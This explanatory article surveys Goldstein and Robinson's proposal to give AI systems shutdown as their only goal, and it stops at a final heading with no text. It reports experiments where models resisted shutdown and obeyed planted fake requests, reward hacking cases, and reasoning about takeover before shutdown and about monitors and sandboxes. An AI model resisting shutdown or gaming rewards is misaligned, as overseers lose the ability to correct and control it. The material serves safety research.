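# Shutdown-seeking AI: Goldstein and Robinson's proposal to make shutdown an AI's final goal

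## The shutdown problem and the proposal

Shutdown-seeking AI is a proposed design for advanced artificial intelligence in which the system's only final goal is to be shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest building such systems and putting obstacles between them and their off-switch. The AI could get past the obstacles by doing useful work for people. It could also get past them with an ability its designers do not want it to have, such as hacking, but it would then shut itself down instead of using the ability against anyone. The proposal addresses an old worry in AI safety that a capable machine may have reason to stop people from turning it off.

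### Why a machine might resist its off-switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the worry with a robot ordered to fetch coffee. Because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell 2019), a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its own off-switch, even if nobody has given it a fear of death. Suppose the robot values delivered coffee at 1 and every other outcome at 0, and expects a 5% chance that someone will press the switch before it delivers the coffee. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 0.95, and disabling it raises that to nearly 1.

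Coffee is this robot's final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake. Disabling the switch is a sub-goal, a means to that end. The robot need not have an inner life to "want" something in this sense. Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that it is enough for the machine to act as if it wanted something. The same reasoning would apply if the final goal were paperclips or a mathematical proof. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals favour the same sub-goals, including self-preservation and gathering resources such as computing power. If the thesis is right, a powerful AI could be dangerous even if its final goal sounds harmless.

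The argument applies only to machines that know about their off-switch and can influence whether it is used. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, presumably does not know that people could turn it off. An agent with a web browser, robot limbs or a channel for talking to people could resist shutdown. Thornley's examples are disabling the switch, making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers, and blocking access to its power source.

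Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, which is a broader notion. A corrigible AI lets its makers shut it down and modify it, repairs its safety mechanisms if they break, and continues to do all this when it rewrites itself or builds other AIs. Goldstein and Robinson use "corrigible" more narrowly, for an AI that will let people change its goals.

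How closely present systems resemble the coffee robot is disputed. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and noted how seven current models responded. Each model could check whether the request came from its authorised operator. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software-repair tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks, and it rose to 47.5% in runs where the model could not check the request.

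Some of the refusals follow the coffee robot's logic. In the developer sessions, about a quarter of the non-compliant replies put the task ahead of the request, and a majority of all non-compliant replies came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. On the command-line tasks, though, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, which is a sensible concern. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* also gives evidence against a survival drive, because in one test environment resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and the mathematical cases for expecting resistance need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of catastrophe.

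These results apply only loosely to the AIs that Goldstein and Robinson discuss. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AIs capable of long-term, strategic planning across a wide range of tasks. The tests by Biyani and colleagues record a model's immediate response to a request it has already received, and give it no opportunity to prepare in advance to resist shutdown.

An agent that can prepare poses a further difficulty, which Thornley (2025) explains in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run, ending in early shutdown, and a long one. If the long run becomes slightly more attractive, the agent prefers it and might resist shutdown; if the short run does, the agent might seek shutdown. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that, under conditions that look innocuous, agents will rarely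 be exactly balanced between the two. Most designers worry about agents that resist shutdown. Thornley remarks that agents that seek it are unlikely to be of much use, but notes that Goldstein and Robinson disagree.

### The proposal

Goldstein and Robinson step off the edge deliberately, on the side of seeking shutdown. An AI that wants nothing except to stop has no motive to protect itself from its own off-switch. Left alone with the switch, however, it would press it at once and do no work at all. Their design therefore has two components:

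- A shutdown goal: the AI's only final goal is being shut down.
- An unfriendly environment: something about the AI's surroundings, or about its own design, keeps it from shutting down before it develops a dangerous capability, and ideally ceases to hold it back once it has.

The environment is "unfriendly" to the AI because it frustrates the AI's only goal. A dangerous capability is any ability that the designers do not want the AI to have, such as hacking or escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The designers use the unfriendly environment to make the AI useful while it lacks the capability, and they give it the shutdown goal so that it will be harmless if the capability appears.

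Goldstein and Robinson call the general strategy beneficial goal misalignment. They contrast it with goal alignment, the attempt to give an AI a goal that matches our own, and use Russell's proposal as their example of goal alignment. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell would build a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them chiefly from human behaviour. It therefore has a reason to leave its off-switch alone. If a person reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the person wants it to stop, so stopping serves its objective. Russell expects such a machine to defer to people, ask permission and allow them to switch it off.

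Goldstein and Robinson think an aligned goal is hard to specify and hard to achieve, because it is tied to everything people care about. Beneficial goal misalignment instead starts from a goal that has nothing to do with human values. Shutdown is easy to describe and, for an AI with access to its own shutdown button, easy to achieve, so the AI doesn't need dangerous sub-goals to reach it. An AI with this goal would not ordinarily be useful to anyone, but it becomes useful if it can't shut down without first doing something people want. It is then in much the same position as an employee who cares nothing for the firm's products but may go home when the day's orders are packed.

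Shutdown is a safe goal because it is easy to reach, but the unfriendly environment makes it hard to reach. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) acknowledges that an AI stuck on the wrong side of the barrier could again find resources and power useful, this time as means to shutting down. An early reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft commented that the task standing between the AI and shutdown still brings most of the standard alignment problems with it, and that the real advantage lies in limiting how capable the AI can become. The proposal's safety therefore depends heavily on how the barrier works.

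### The button in the safe

In the paper's main example, the designers worry that an AI will learn to hack. They give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, and they lock the button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes. Then they offer the AI access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks.

An AI that cannot hack cannot open the safe by itself, so it has to do the work, which benefits its designers. Goldstein and Robinson add in parentheses that the designers might also let it shut down without cracking the safe, once it has achieved enough of their goals. This remark, which is missing from the example in the 2023 draft, fills a gap. If "access" meant only a chance to try the lock, it would be useless to an AI that could not crack the codes, and the AI would have no evident reason to work for it. Strictly, an AI that earns its shutdown this way stops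 before it has any dangerous capability, which the definition of an unfriendly environment seems to rule out. The definition is best read as requiring the barrier to block every early exit except the one the designers choose to grant.

An AI that does learn to hack can reach shutdown sooner by cracking the codes, opening the safe and pressing the button. The designers lose the system and any unfinished work, but the AI has used its hacking to open a safe rather than to attack a bank or a power grid. The designers also learn that it can hack, and can build a new version with better barriers. Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI that shuts down before doing anything useful would show that its designers were not yet good enough at building its environment. They add that people should then be relieved that shutdown was all it wanted.

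So the authors can live with either outcome. A weak AI is useful and lacks the means to do the particular harm that its designers fear, and a dangerous one removes itself. But the second half of this rests on an assumption about effort, which a blog post, Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment We Came up with by Looking* (2026), brings into the open. Let *w* be the effort of doing the assigned work, *b* the effort of breaking into the safe, and *h* the effort of getting shut down by harming people. The designers need

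*w* < *b* < *h*.

For an AI that cannot hack, *b* is very large, and working is the easiest way to get to the button. As its hacking improves, *b* falls, and once breaking in takes less effort than the remaining work, the AI opens the safe. People remain unharmed as long as *h* is the largest of the three. The example doesn't guarantee this, because an AI that can break into a safe may also have become better at threatening or deceiving its operators. Soares and colleagues had objected in 2015 that an AI that values its own shutdown would manipulate people into pressing the button, and they preferred to make the AI indifferent to whether people pressed it.

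### Origins and the dispute over novelty

The idea appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place, before it reached print. Eric Zhang posted *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* there on 19 May 2023. The title refers to a creature in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that exists to complete one task, finds existence painful, and vanishes when the task is done. Zhang describes the shutdown problem as avoiding both an AI that resists shutdown and one that seeks it, and recommends deliberately making the AI want to stop.

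In Zhang's version, human operators normally switch the AI off, but it can also shut itself down by solving a "tripwire problem". In AI safety, a tripwire is a mechanism that shuts an AI down when it detects a sign of danger. The problem should be hard enough that the AI ordinarily works on its assigned task, but easy enough that the AI solves it long before it could do anything drastic. Zhang's AI has the programmers' task as a secondary aim, whereas Goldstein and Robinson's has shutdown as its only final goal and treats the task purely as a means.

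Zhang was unsure whether anyone had proposed this before. Twelve days later, on 31 May, Goldstein posted the draft that he and Robinson had written for a fellowship programme at the Center for AI Safety, and someone soon linked to it in a comment under Zhang's post. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper in December 2023, published it online on 6 June 2024 and placed it in a 2025 issue. The idea reappeared under the same cartoon name in August 2026, when Slime Mold Time Mold presented "Meeseeks alignment" after noticing how often game-playing programs on a list of AI misbehaviour had killed their own characters or paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

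Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on the forum, quickly commented that others had proposed the draft's idea before, "as their citations indicate", and that this version added nothing particularly novel or good. Goldstein and Robinson's side replied that Soares and colleagues had considered shutdown-seeking agents only briefly before dismissing them, and asked for any other work that proposed such agents. Gwern declined, having never kept track of the idea because it was "not useful". Another reader remembered about a decade of discussion, mostly in scattered comment threads, but had no link either. An academic objected that it was "an epistemic train wreck" to repeat such a claim and then refuse to substantiate it, as Gwern had done.

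Gwern's remark about the citations has some merit. The draft's bibliography already listed *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), and Goldstein and Robinson cite its proof that an idealised agent whose rewards are all negative will seek its own death. That proof is a mathematical precursor to the shutdown goal, and Zhang had described a version of the goal with a tripwire twelve days before the draft appeared. Nobody in the thread produced an earlier source for the full arrangement, in which shutdown is the AI's only final goal and the AI must either work for it or break its way to it.

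## Is shutdown a safe goal that can be taught?

The button in the safe works only if designers can give an AI the goal of shutting down and the AI does not pursue that goal by dangerous means. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than alternative goals, and that an AI seeking it is unlikely to take extreme measures to achieve it. Both arguments depend on what counts as shutting down.

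### Defining and rewarding shutdown

In reinforcement learning, an AI tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers have to state a goal that would be safe for the AI to pursue, and then write a reward function that teaches that goal rather than a different one. Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is well suited to the first task because it can be measured. Designers have good reasons to let an AGI monitor its own computing power, since this helps it plan its work. They could then define shutdown as bringing its compute use below a threshold.

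This definition does not specify how long the AI has to stay below the threshold or which computers count. An AI that moved its work to rented servers would show very little computing on its original hardware, even though it was still running.

Writing the reward function is the harder part, and Goldstein and Robinson give two examples of designers getting it wrong. One team wanted an AI to stack Lego blocks and rewarded it for the height of the second block's underside, so the AI flipped the block over. Another AI was supposed to pick up a simulated ball, but it learned to hover its hand in front of the ball so that the human judges thought it had grasped the ball. For shutdown, they suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the AI a large reward every time it presses the button. Designers could use the same goal for any job, changing only the task the AI must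 complete to be shut down. By contrast, a safe goal for making paperclips might not help someone designing an AI to manage businesses.

Goldstein and Robinson admit that this training could go wrong in the same way. The AI may come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, which would give it a reason to disable the shutdown mechanism so that it could press the button and stay on. If every press in training leads to shutdown, the rewards cannot rule this out, because an AI with either goal would behave the same way and earn the same reward. Adding training episodes in which the button is disconnected and pressing it earns nothing would help to separate the two goals, but only for the kinds of disconnection the designers anticipated.

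Rewarding shutdown itself, however the AI brings it about, has a different danger. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer warns that an AI whose goal is to shut down may do so by some route other than the button, such as blowing up the world. An AI whose goal is to press the button may instead find a way to press it without shutting down, then press it repeatedly or gather resources to make sure the press has registered. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down. In principle this excludes both outcomes, but designers would still have to teach the combined goal, and in simple button training it earns the same rewards as the other two.

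Another problem arises if designers reward progress towards shutdown. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse an agent that moves between three states. It starts in a common state, which gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It then passes through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to a goal state with a large reward *M*, and returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving. But if the reward function mistakenly gives *M*/20 for being in the intermediate state, and the wait in the common state is long enough, the agent scores best by staying in the intermediate state for good. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect when *M* is large and the wait is long. They also describe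 an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function of this kind. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Shutdown ends all further reward, so an AI that is also rewarded for being near the shutdown button may put off pressing it. Suppose shutting down earns a reward of 20 and each minute beside the button earns 1. After 21 minutes, the AI has collected more than shutdown would have given it, so it has a reason to stay on. Marklund and colleagues offer the shutdown case only as a thought experiment, and designers could avoid the problem by rewarding only the button press. They may be tempted to reward useful work too, because rewards for progress speed up learning and useful work is a step towards shutdown in the shutdown-seeking design. An AI trained that way might end up preferring the work to shutdown.

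### Negative rewards and the death of an agent

As a possible remedy for the button problem, Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the shutdown goal into the structure of the rewards, and they refer to the theorems of Martin and colleagues. These concern AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent that can learn any computable environment, and some close relatives. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI's model of the world has a technical oddity: the probabilities of all the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, in the sense that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions:

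probability of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

If the probabilities of the percepts add up to 0.97, for instance, the agent has a 3% chance of dying at that step. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. This value follows from the formula for expected reward, which adds nothing for steps after death, so nobody has to program it in.

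Two further theorems deal with an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and it has some option worth more than 0, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. For example, suppose an agent has three steps left to live, each with a reward of 0.5, and doesn't discount later rewards. Living is worth 1.5 and dying is worth 0, so the agent lives. If every reward is lowered by 1, living is worth −1.5 while dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

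This is surprising because adding the same number to every reward ordinarily doesn't change what an agent does. It does here because the value of death stays at 0 while the other values fall. If the designers explicitly included a death state in the model and lowered its reward by 1 as well, the agent would receive −1 for being dead at each of the three steps, or −3 in total, and would prefer life again.

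An agent with negative rewards doesn't value pressing a button for its own sake. It gains nothing by pressing a dummy button, because the negative rewards continue. But the theorem applies equally to every way of dying, so a destructive death is worth as much to the agent as a harmless one, and this half of Conitzer's dilemma remains.

The theorems also describe agents that nobody could build, since no computer could do their calculations exactly. Martin and colleagues say it would be naive to expect all agents to conform to the theorems. An agent that has to learn about its environment also behaves less simply than one that already knows it. Each time it survives a step that might have killed it, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, because the only contrary evidence would be its own death, which it can't learn from. If an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that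 every step carries a 10% risk of death and that there is no risk, it will give the risky hypothesis a probability of about 26% after surviving ten steps and about 11% after twenty, even if that hypothesis is true. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it is actually following goes to zero.

AIXI may still believe that it would die if it did something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. A learning agent like AIXI could therefore keep seeking an off-switch it had never pressed, but it could not confirm from experience that the switch worked. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the training program keeps running after each episode and can adjust the AI after a shutdown.

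Martin and colleagues proposed using negative rewards as a tripwire. Other tripwires require designers to specify a condition the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way round it. An agent that seeks its own death needs no such condition, because it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They called the idea tentative and conceded that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

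### Entrenchment

An AI may learn exactly the goal that its designers intended and still pursue it to excess. Goldstein and Robinson use the word entrenchment for the case in which an AI spends ever more resources on making sure that it has really reached its goal. They derive it from three assumptions:

- The AI maximises expected utility, meaning that it weighs the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total.
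- The AI is "regular": it gives every contingent event some positive probability, and so is never completely certain of success.
- The AI assigns utility only to having at least reached its goal.

Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making them, it still assigns some probability to having failed, perhaps because it miscounted. With a million paperclips it may be 99.999% confident, but making another batch or inspecting them again would raise its confidence slightly, and it values nothing else. It therefore continues until it competes with humanity for resources. A goal of exactly a thousand paperclips removes the reason to make more, though the AI could still keep recounting them. A deadline may also help, unless the AI is unsure what time it is.

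An AI that makes paperclips can keep checking whether it has succeeded, but one that has shut down cannot. It can no longer entrench either, so any entrenchment has to come before a successful attempt. Goldstein and Robinson add an argument from Descartes' cogito ("I think, therefore I am"). A thinking agent can be certain that it exists. If shutting down means ceasing to exist, an AI that is still thinking can be certain that it has not shut down, and it can never falsely believe that it has, whereas it could be wrong about having made a thousand paperclips.

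However, the cogito covers only the present moment. An AI about to press the button cannot tell from its own existence whether the button will work, or whether someone will switch the AI back on next week. A regular AI gives some probability to the button failing and to being switched back on, and it can take precautions before it presses. The argument also needs a stricter definition of shutdown than the compute threshold, because an AI below the threshold may still exist and think, only more slowly. If it misreads its compute use, it can be as wrong about its success as the paperclip maker.

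### Revival and copies

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that people could not permanently disable it while it was off. This is more likely if the AI has a second goal to return to. They also worry that training might accidentally produce an AI whose goal is to shut down as many times as possible. Rewarding every press of the off-switch makes this goal easy to learn, and an AI that learned it would also seek control of the on-switch.

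Goldstein and Robinson expect less entrenchment from an AI that wants to shut down permanently. A reader of the 2023 draft objected that this AI would have a reason to disempower humanity permanently before shutting down, since people might otherwise revive it. Another reader suggested that it might start a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to repair or power it. Goldstein and Robinson discuss a similar fear, that the AI's attempt to shut down might fail and people might then prevent it from ever trying again. They answer that attacking humanity first is less reliable, because people may defeat the AI and block its goal, whereas a plain attempt at shutdown will probably succeed.

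How well this answer works depends on how likely the AI is to succeed at a takeover. Suppose that shutting down at once gives the AI a 99% chance of staying off for good. Suppose also that if it tries to disempower people first, it will stay off for good if the takeover succeeds and run forever if it fails. The takeover is then the better option only if its chance of success is above 99%. An AI with a 50% chance of success should shut down at once, while an AI with a 99.9% chance should take over first. So the answer works for weak AIs but fails for very strong ones, which the proposal most needs to make safe.

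In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson add that people who notice an attempted takeover can always let the AI shut down immediately. This might cut the attempt short, but if a failed takeover still ends in shutdown, with the same 99% chance of staying off, the AI loses nothing by trying. Any chance of success, however small, then makes attempting a takeover the better option. Conitzer proposes making a quick shutdown part of the goal, which would give the AI a reason not to try.

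Designers could also make revival less likely, for example by deleting the system after it shuts down. But Goldstein and Robinson want people to learn from each shutdown and build an improved version. Whether the new version counts as a revival depends on what the AI considers itself to be. One of their reviewers suggested a particularly dangerous case, in which an AI that considers itself identical to all its copies and similar versions might try to destroy the world to make sure they all stay off. An AI might also believe that it dies when it splits into two, or that it ceases to exist every time it changes. If it believed the latter, it would already be getting what it wants at every moment, so the promise of shutdown could hardly motivate it to work.

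### Language models and their instructions

Gwern, who had dismissed the 2023 draft as unoriginal, also raised two technical objections to it. One was that the button training would not generalise. A model with experience of many tasks would learn to use the button in the one environment where pressing it is rewarded. It would quickly notice when it was in a different environment, and would have no reason to look for a button there.

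Gwern's other objection was that "itself" has no clear meaning for a language model. Shutting itself down might mean ending a single run of the network, which happens anyway whenever the model produces the next piece of text. It might also mean stopping every running instance, or erasing every copy of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), including copies on other people's machines. A compressed or retrained copy may or may not count. Strictly speaking, such a copy computes a different function, so a model that cared only about itself could ignore it. Designers could ask the model to treat anything that would be harmful to leave running as itself, but Gwern thought a model able to apply this test would already have solved a harder problem than shutdown.

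Goldstein replied that language agents might avoid the training problem. These programs store an AI's memories and plans in ordinary language and use a language model to decide what to do next. Designers can give them a goal in English, and "your goal is to be shut down" is clearer than an instruction to promote human flourishing. For one such design, Goldstein suggested defining shutdown as no longer adding anything to the agent's memory record. As for "itself", Goldstein expected an agent with human-level general intelligence to have some representation of what it is. Gwern answered that an agent could go on acting with its memory record frozen, or keep the same notes elsewhere.

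Whether a model follows an instruction in English also depends on everything else that shapes its behavior. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* gives the example of a model trained to complete every objective it receives. If this model were told to shut down quickly, and to do some other task only if it could not, it might postpone the shutdown until it had done the task as well as possible.

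Recent experiments give some idea of how far wording can control a model's response to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer version of the instruction left Grok 4 at 67%, and one that put shutdown above every other instruction lowered it to 2%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cautions that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model.

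Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind used a similar environment for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. The model complied in 7% of runs without any warning, in 84% when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs with clearer wording that put shutdown first. It also complied every time when told that its machine would be wiped and the model replaced, and every time when the shutdown came after the task was finished, as it would in the shutdown-seeking design. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and other researchers' attempts at a clear instruction worked less well in the same environment.

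These results support Goldstein's reply to some extent, since models did give shutdown priority when a prompt stated it plainly enough. They also show that a single sentence can make a large difference to whether a model complies. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues (October 2026), models working in recorded developer sessions ignored 2.7% of plain requests to stop, but only 0.3% of notices that the task had been cancelled. One model, Qwen 3.8 27B, ignored 18.2% of plain requests. When a warning about its token budget ended with an order to terminate, Kimi K3 treated the warning as a reason to finish quickly. Models can also obey shutdown requests that they should ignore. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in the files and data that models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped in one.

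All of these experiments test whether a model accepts shutdown while pursuing some other goal. There appears to be no published test of a model trained or instructed to seek shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) comes a little closer by investigating whether researchers can shift a small model's choices from avoiding shutdown to accepting it without affecting its answers on other tasks. But a model that accepts shutdown may not seek it. Gwern's prediction about button training therefore remains untested. Researchers could test it in a fairly small experiment by training a model on several kinds of off-switch and then putting it in an unfamiliar environment with a new one.

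## Making dangerous capabilities the way to shutdown

A shutdown goal protects people only if the AI can reach its off-switch in time. Goldstein and Robinson want the AI to reach it when it develops a dangerous capability, so that the goal works as a tripwire. They call this perhaps the proposal's biggest advantage. Developers ordinarily have to keep checking what an AI can do after they release it. They could check a shutdown-seeking AI less, because its goal would give it a reason to shut down as soon as it could.

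Other tripwires depend more on people. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwire capabilities" in AI companies' safety frameworks, which are abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and would therefore call for strong, possibly costly precautions. People have to detect these abilities and pay for the precautions. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* points out that automatic monitoring of an AI's thoughts or actions has a different weakness, since designers may not know what to look for and the AI may try to hide it. A shutdown-seeking AI has no reason to hide from its tripwire, because triggering it would achieve the AI's goal of being shut down.

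An incident in July 2026 shows the appeal of this approach. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), two OpenAI agents roamed the internet for over four days before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had wanted to shut down and had known of an off-switch on the open internet, they could have stopped themselves soon after getting online.

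### What each exit detects

Besides the button in the safe, Goldstein and Robinson give three examples. In one, designers who worry about internet access put the shutdown protocol on a website, so that an AI that learns to get online finds the protocol and uses it. This setup detects internet access however the AI obtained it, but it misses an AI that can do harm offline, for instance by sabotaging the machinery it runs. It could also raise a false alarm if the AI came across a copy of the protocol in its training data.

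Another example is a robot in a locked room, with a clearly marked shutdown button on the other side of the door. This setup detects a robot that can get out, but not software that copies itself over a network while the robot stays in the room.

In the last example, the barrier to shutdown is a command rather than a physical obstacle. The designers want an obedient AI, so they give it the goal of shutting down and command it not to. It can then shut down only if it learns to disobey. This detects disobedience only to that command, and an AI might obey it while ignoring others. Gwern objected in the forum thread that a model would learn such contradictory commands as one more special case and would not generalize from them.

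Designers who fear several capabilities therefore need several routes to shutdown. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* suggests some that don't involve locks. A hard general problem would cap the AI's overall ability, and an easy problem just outside its assigned field would reveal whether it was thinking about subjects it was supposed to leave alone. Designers could also present a problem so that only an AI aware of its own situation would notice it.

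An AI that has the dangerous capability may be unable to shut down, or one that lacks it may be able to. In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson ruled out both errors by requiring that the AI be able to shut down "if, and only if" it develops the capability. The published paper keeps the "if" and drops the "only if". Goldstein and Robinson now say that an AI that can shut down before it develops the capability is less beneficial than it might have been, but could still be quite beneficial.

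In Goldstein and Robinson's revised definition of an unfriendly environment, the barrier to shutdown must hold until the AI develops the dangerous capability, but only "ideally" gives way then. A tripwire needs the opposite priorities, because losing some work to an early shutdown is better than leaving a dangerous AI running behind a barrier that never gives way.

### Does the proposal encourage dangerous capabilities?

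An AI that can reach shutdown by hacking has a reason to learn to hack. Goldstein and Robinson addressed this problem in a footnote that appears in the draft but not in the published paper. Designers would give the AI the conditional goal of shutting down if it develops the dangerous capability, or "shut down if you can" for short. Goldstein and Robinson read this as "either do not develop the capability, or shut down". An AI satisfies this goal if it never learns to hack, so the goal gives it no reason to learn. If it learns anyway, it can satisfy the goal only by shutting down. They noted that writing a reward function with this structure would be a challenge.

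The conditional goal also has a more basic problem. If an AI without the dangerous capability has already met its goal, shutdown gives it no reason to work. Designers would have to add a second goal to make it useful, and would lose the simplicity of having only one.

In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson respond instead that shutdown-seeking AIs may be safer than others even if they are keener to develop dangerous capabilities, because they will use those capabilities only to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson also doubt that these AIs would be keener, since hacking and similar abilities help with most goals. In a well-designed environment, an AI would need a large leap in ability to shut down without doing its assigned work. A weak AI might not even be able to work out which abilities it needs.

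Unlike most other AIs, this one would need a dangerous capability to reach its goal. A coffee-fetching robot might find hacking useful, but it can fetch coffee without it. Training could widen the difference. If designers reward an AI whenever it shuts down, and it sometimes gets to the shutdown button by hacking, they are training it to hack. They could avoid this by letting it earn access to the button during training and adding the security barrier afterwards.

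The more capability an AI must gain before it can shut itself down, the less tempted it is to try, but the more dangerous it may be by the time it succeeds.

### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer deliberately makes shutdown easy to reach for an AI that breaks out of its inner sandbox. This sandbox is just strong enough that a breakout would begin to worry the AI's designers. An outer sandbox, which they make as difficult and slow to escape as they can, surrounds it. An extremely simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the two. The AI interacts with the world through a restricted interface, such as text messages.

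The designers tell the AI how it can get out of the inner sandbox. If they fear unrestricted web access, they set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox the first time the AI visits it or gets a person to visit it. If they fear that the AI will understand people well enough to manipulate them, they set puzzles about human minds that also open the inner sandbox when solved. They make these puzzles easier than manipulating a real person.

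An AI that can't shut itself down still needs something to do. Conitzer suggests telling it that its primary goal is to shut down and that, if it fails, its secondary objective is to help people. Goldstein and Robinson give the AI shutdown as its only final goal, which Conitzer also allows. With a secondary objective, designers can use all their other alignment methods to make the AI's work safe and keep the shutdown goal as a failsafe.

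The AI might still waste time looking for ways to shut down. Conitzer thinks designers can make it so that, after a short attempt, the AI does better to give up the search and work on the task, at least for a good while.

### An informal proof

Conitzer describes an AI's abilities by a "capabilities vector", which is a list of scores, one for each ability. Let *c* be any dangerous list. The proof assumes that there is another list *a*, with a lower score for every ability, such that:

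- **Exit:** any AI with the scores in *a* or better can break out of the inner sandbox.
- **Gradual progress:** developers will at some point try an AI with scores *b*, where *a* < *b* < *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try a more powerful one.
- **Departure:** this AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- **Restraint:** people will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

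These assumptions imply that nobody will ever create an AI with the dangerous scores *c*. Before reaching *c*, developers would try an AI with scores *b*. That AI would break out and press the button, and people would then stop before they reached *c*.

In an invented example, a model needs a score of 5 on a single ability to reach shutdown and becomes dangerous at 7. A model that scores 4 can't reach shutdown, so it does its work. The next model scores 6. It shuts down before it is dangerous, and the developers cancel its planned successor, which would have scored 8.

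Now suppose the models' scores jump straight from 4 to 8. The model that scores 8 can reach the shutdown button, and will press it if it has the right goal, but it is already dangerous by then. No weaker model could reach the button, so the developers have had no earlier shutdown to warn them.

Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and offers the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof.

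### Unforeseen capabilities and sudden jumps

Designers have to foresee every dangerous capability in order to give the AI an exit, a way to shut down, before that capability becomes dangerous. Each capability also needs its own exit. If an exit required a score of 5 in both hacking and persuasion, an AI that scored 9 in hacking and 2 in persuasion could not use it. Conitzer notes that designers who overlook a capability may still be lucky, because the AI may first develop another one that has an exit.

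Even when everybody foresees a danger, the task that leads to shutdown may require the wrong level of capability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) suggests that this is true of the safe in Goldstein and Robinson's main example. Claude Mythos Preview had already found vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software that researchers pointed it at, including major cryptographic libraries. Those vulnerabilities were mistakes in how programmers had implemented the codes. Later, the researchers found that the model could also discover flaws in the mathematics of the codes themselves. An AI might therefore be able to break into ordinary software long before it could open a safe with sound, carefully implemented cryptography. On the invented scale, it might become dangerous at 7 but be unable to reach shutdown until 9.

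There is also reason to doubt the assumption that progress is gradual. According to Anthropic, language models went in one year from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. This may not have been a single jump, since developers may test several models in a year. But they would have to finish evaluating each model before trying the next, and choose a test that detected the ability while it was still developing.

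### An AI that stays

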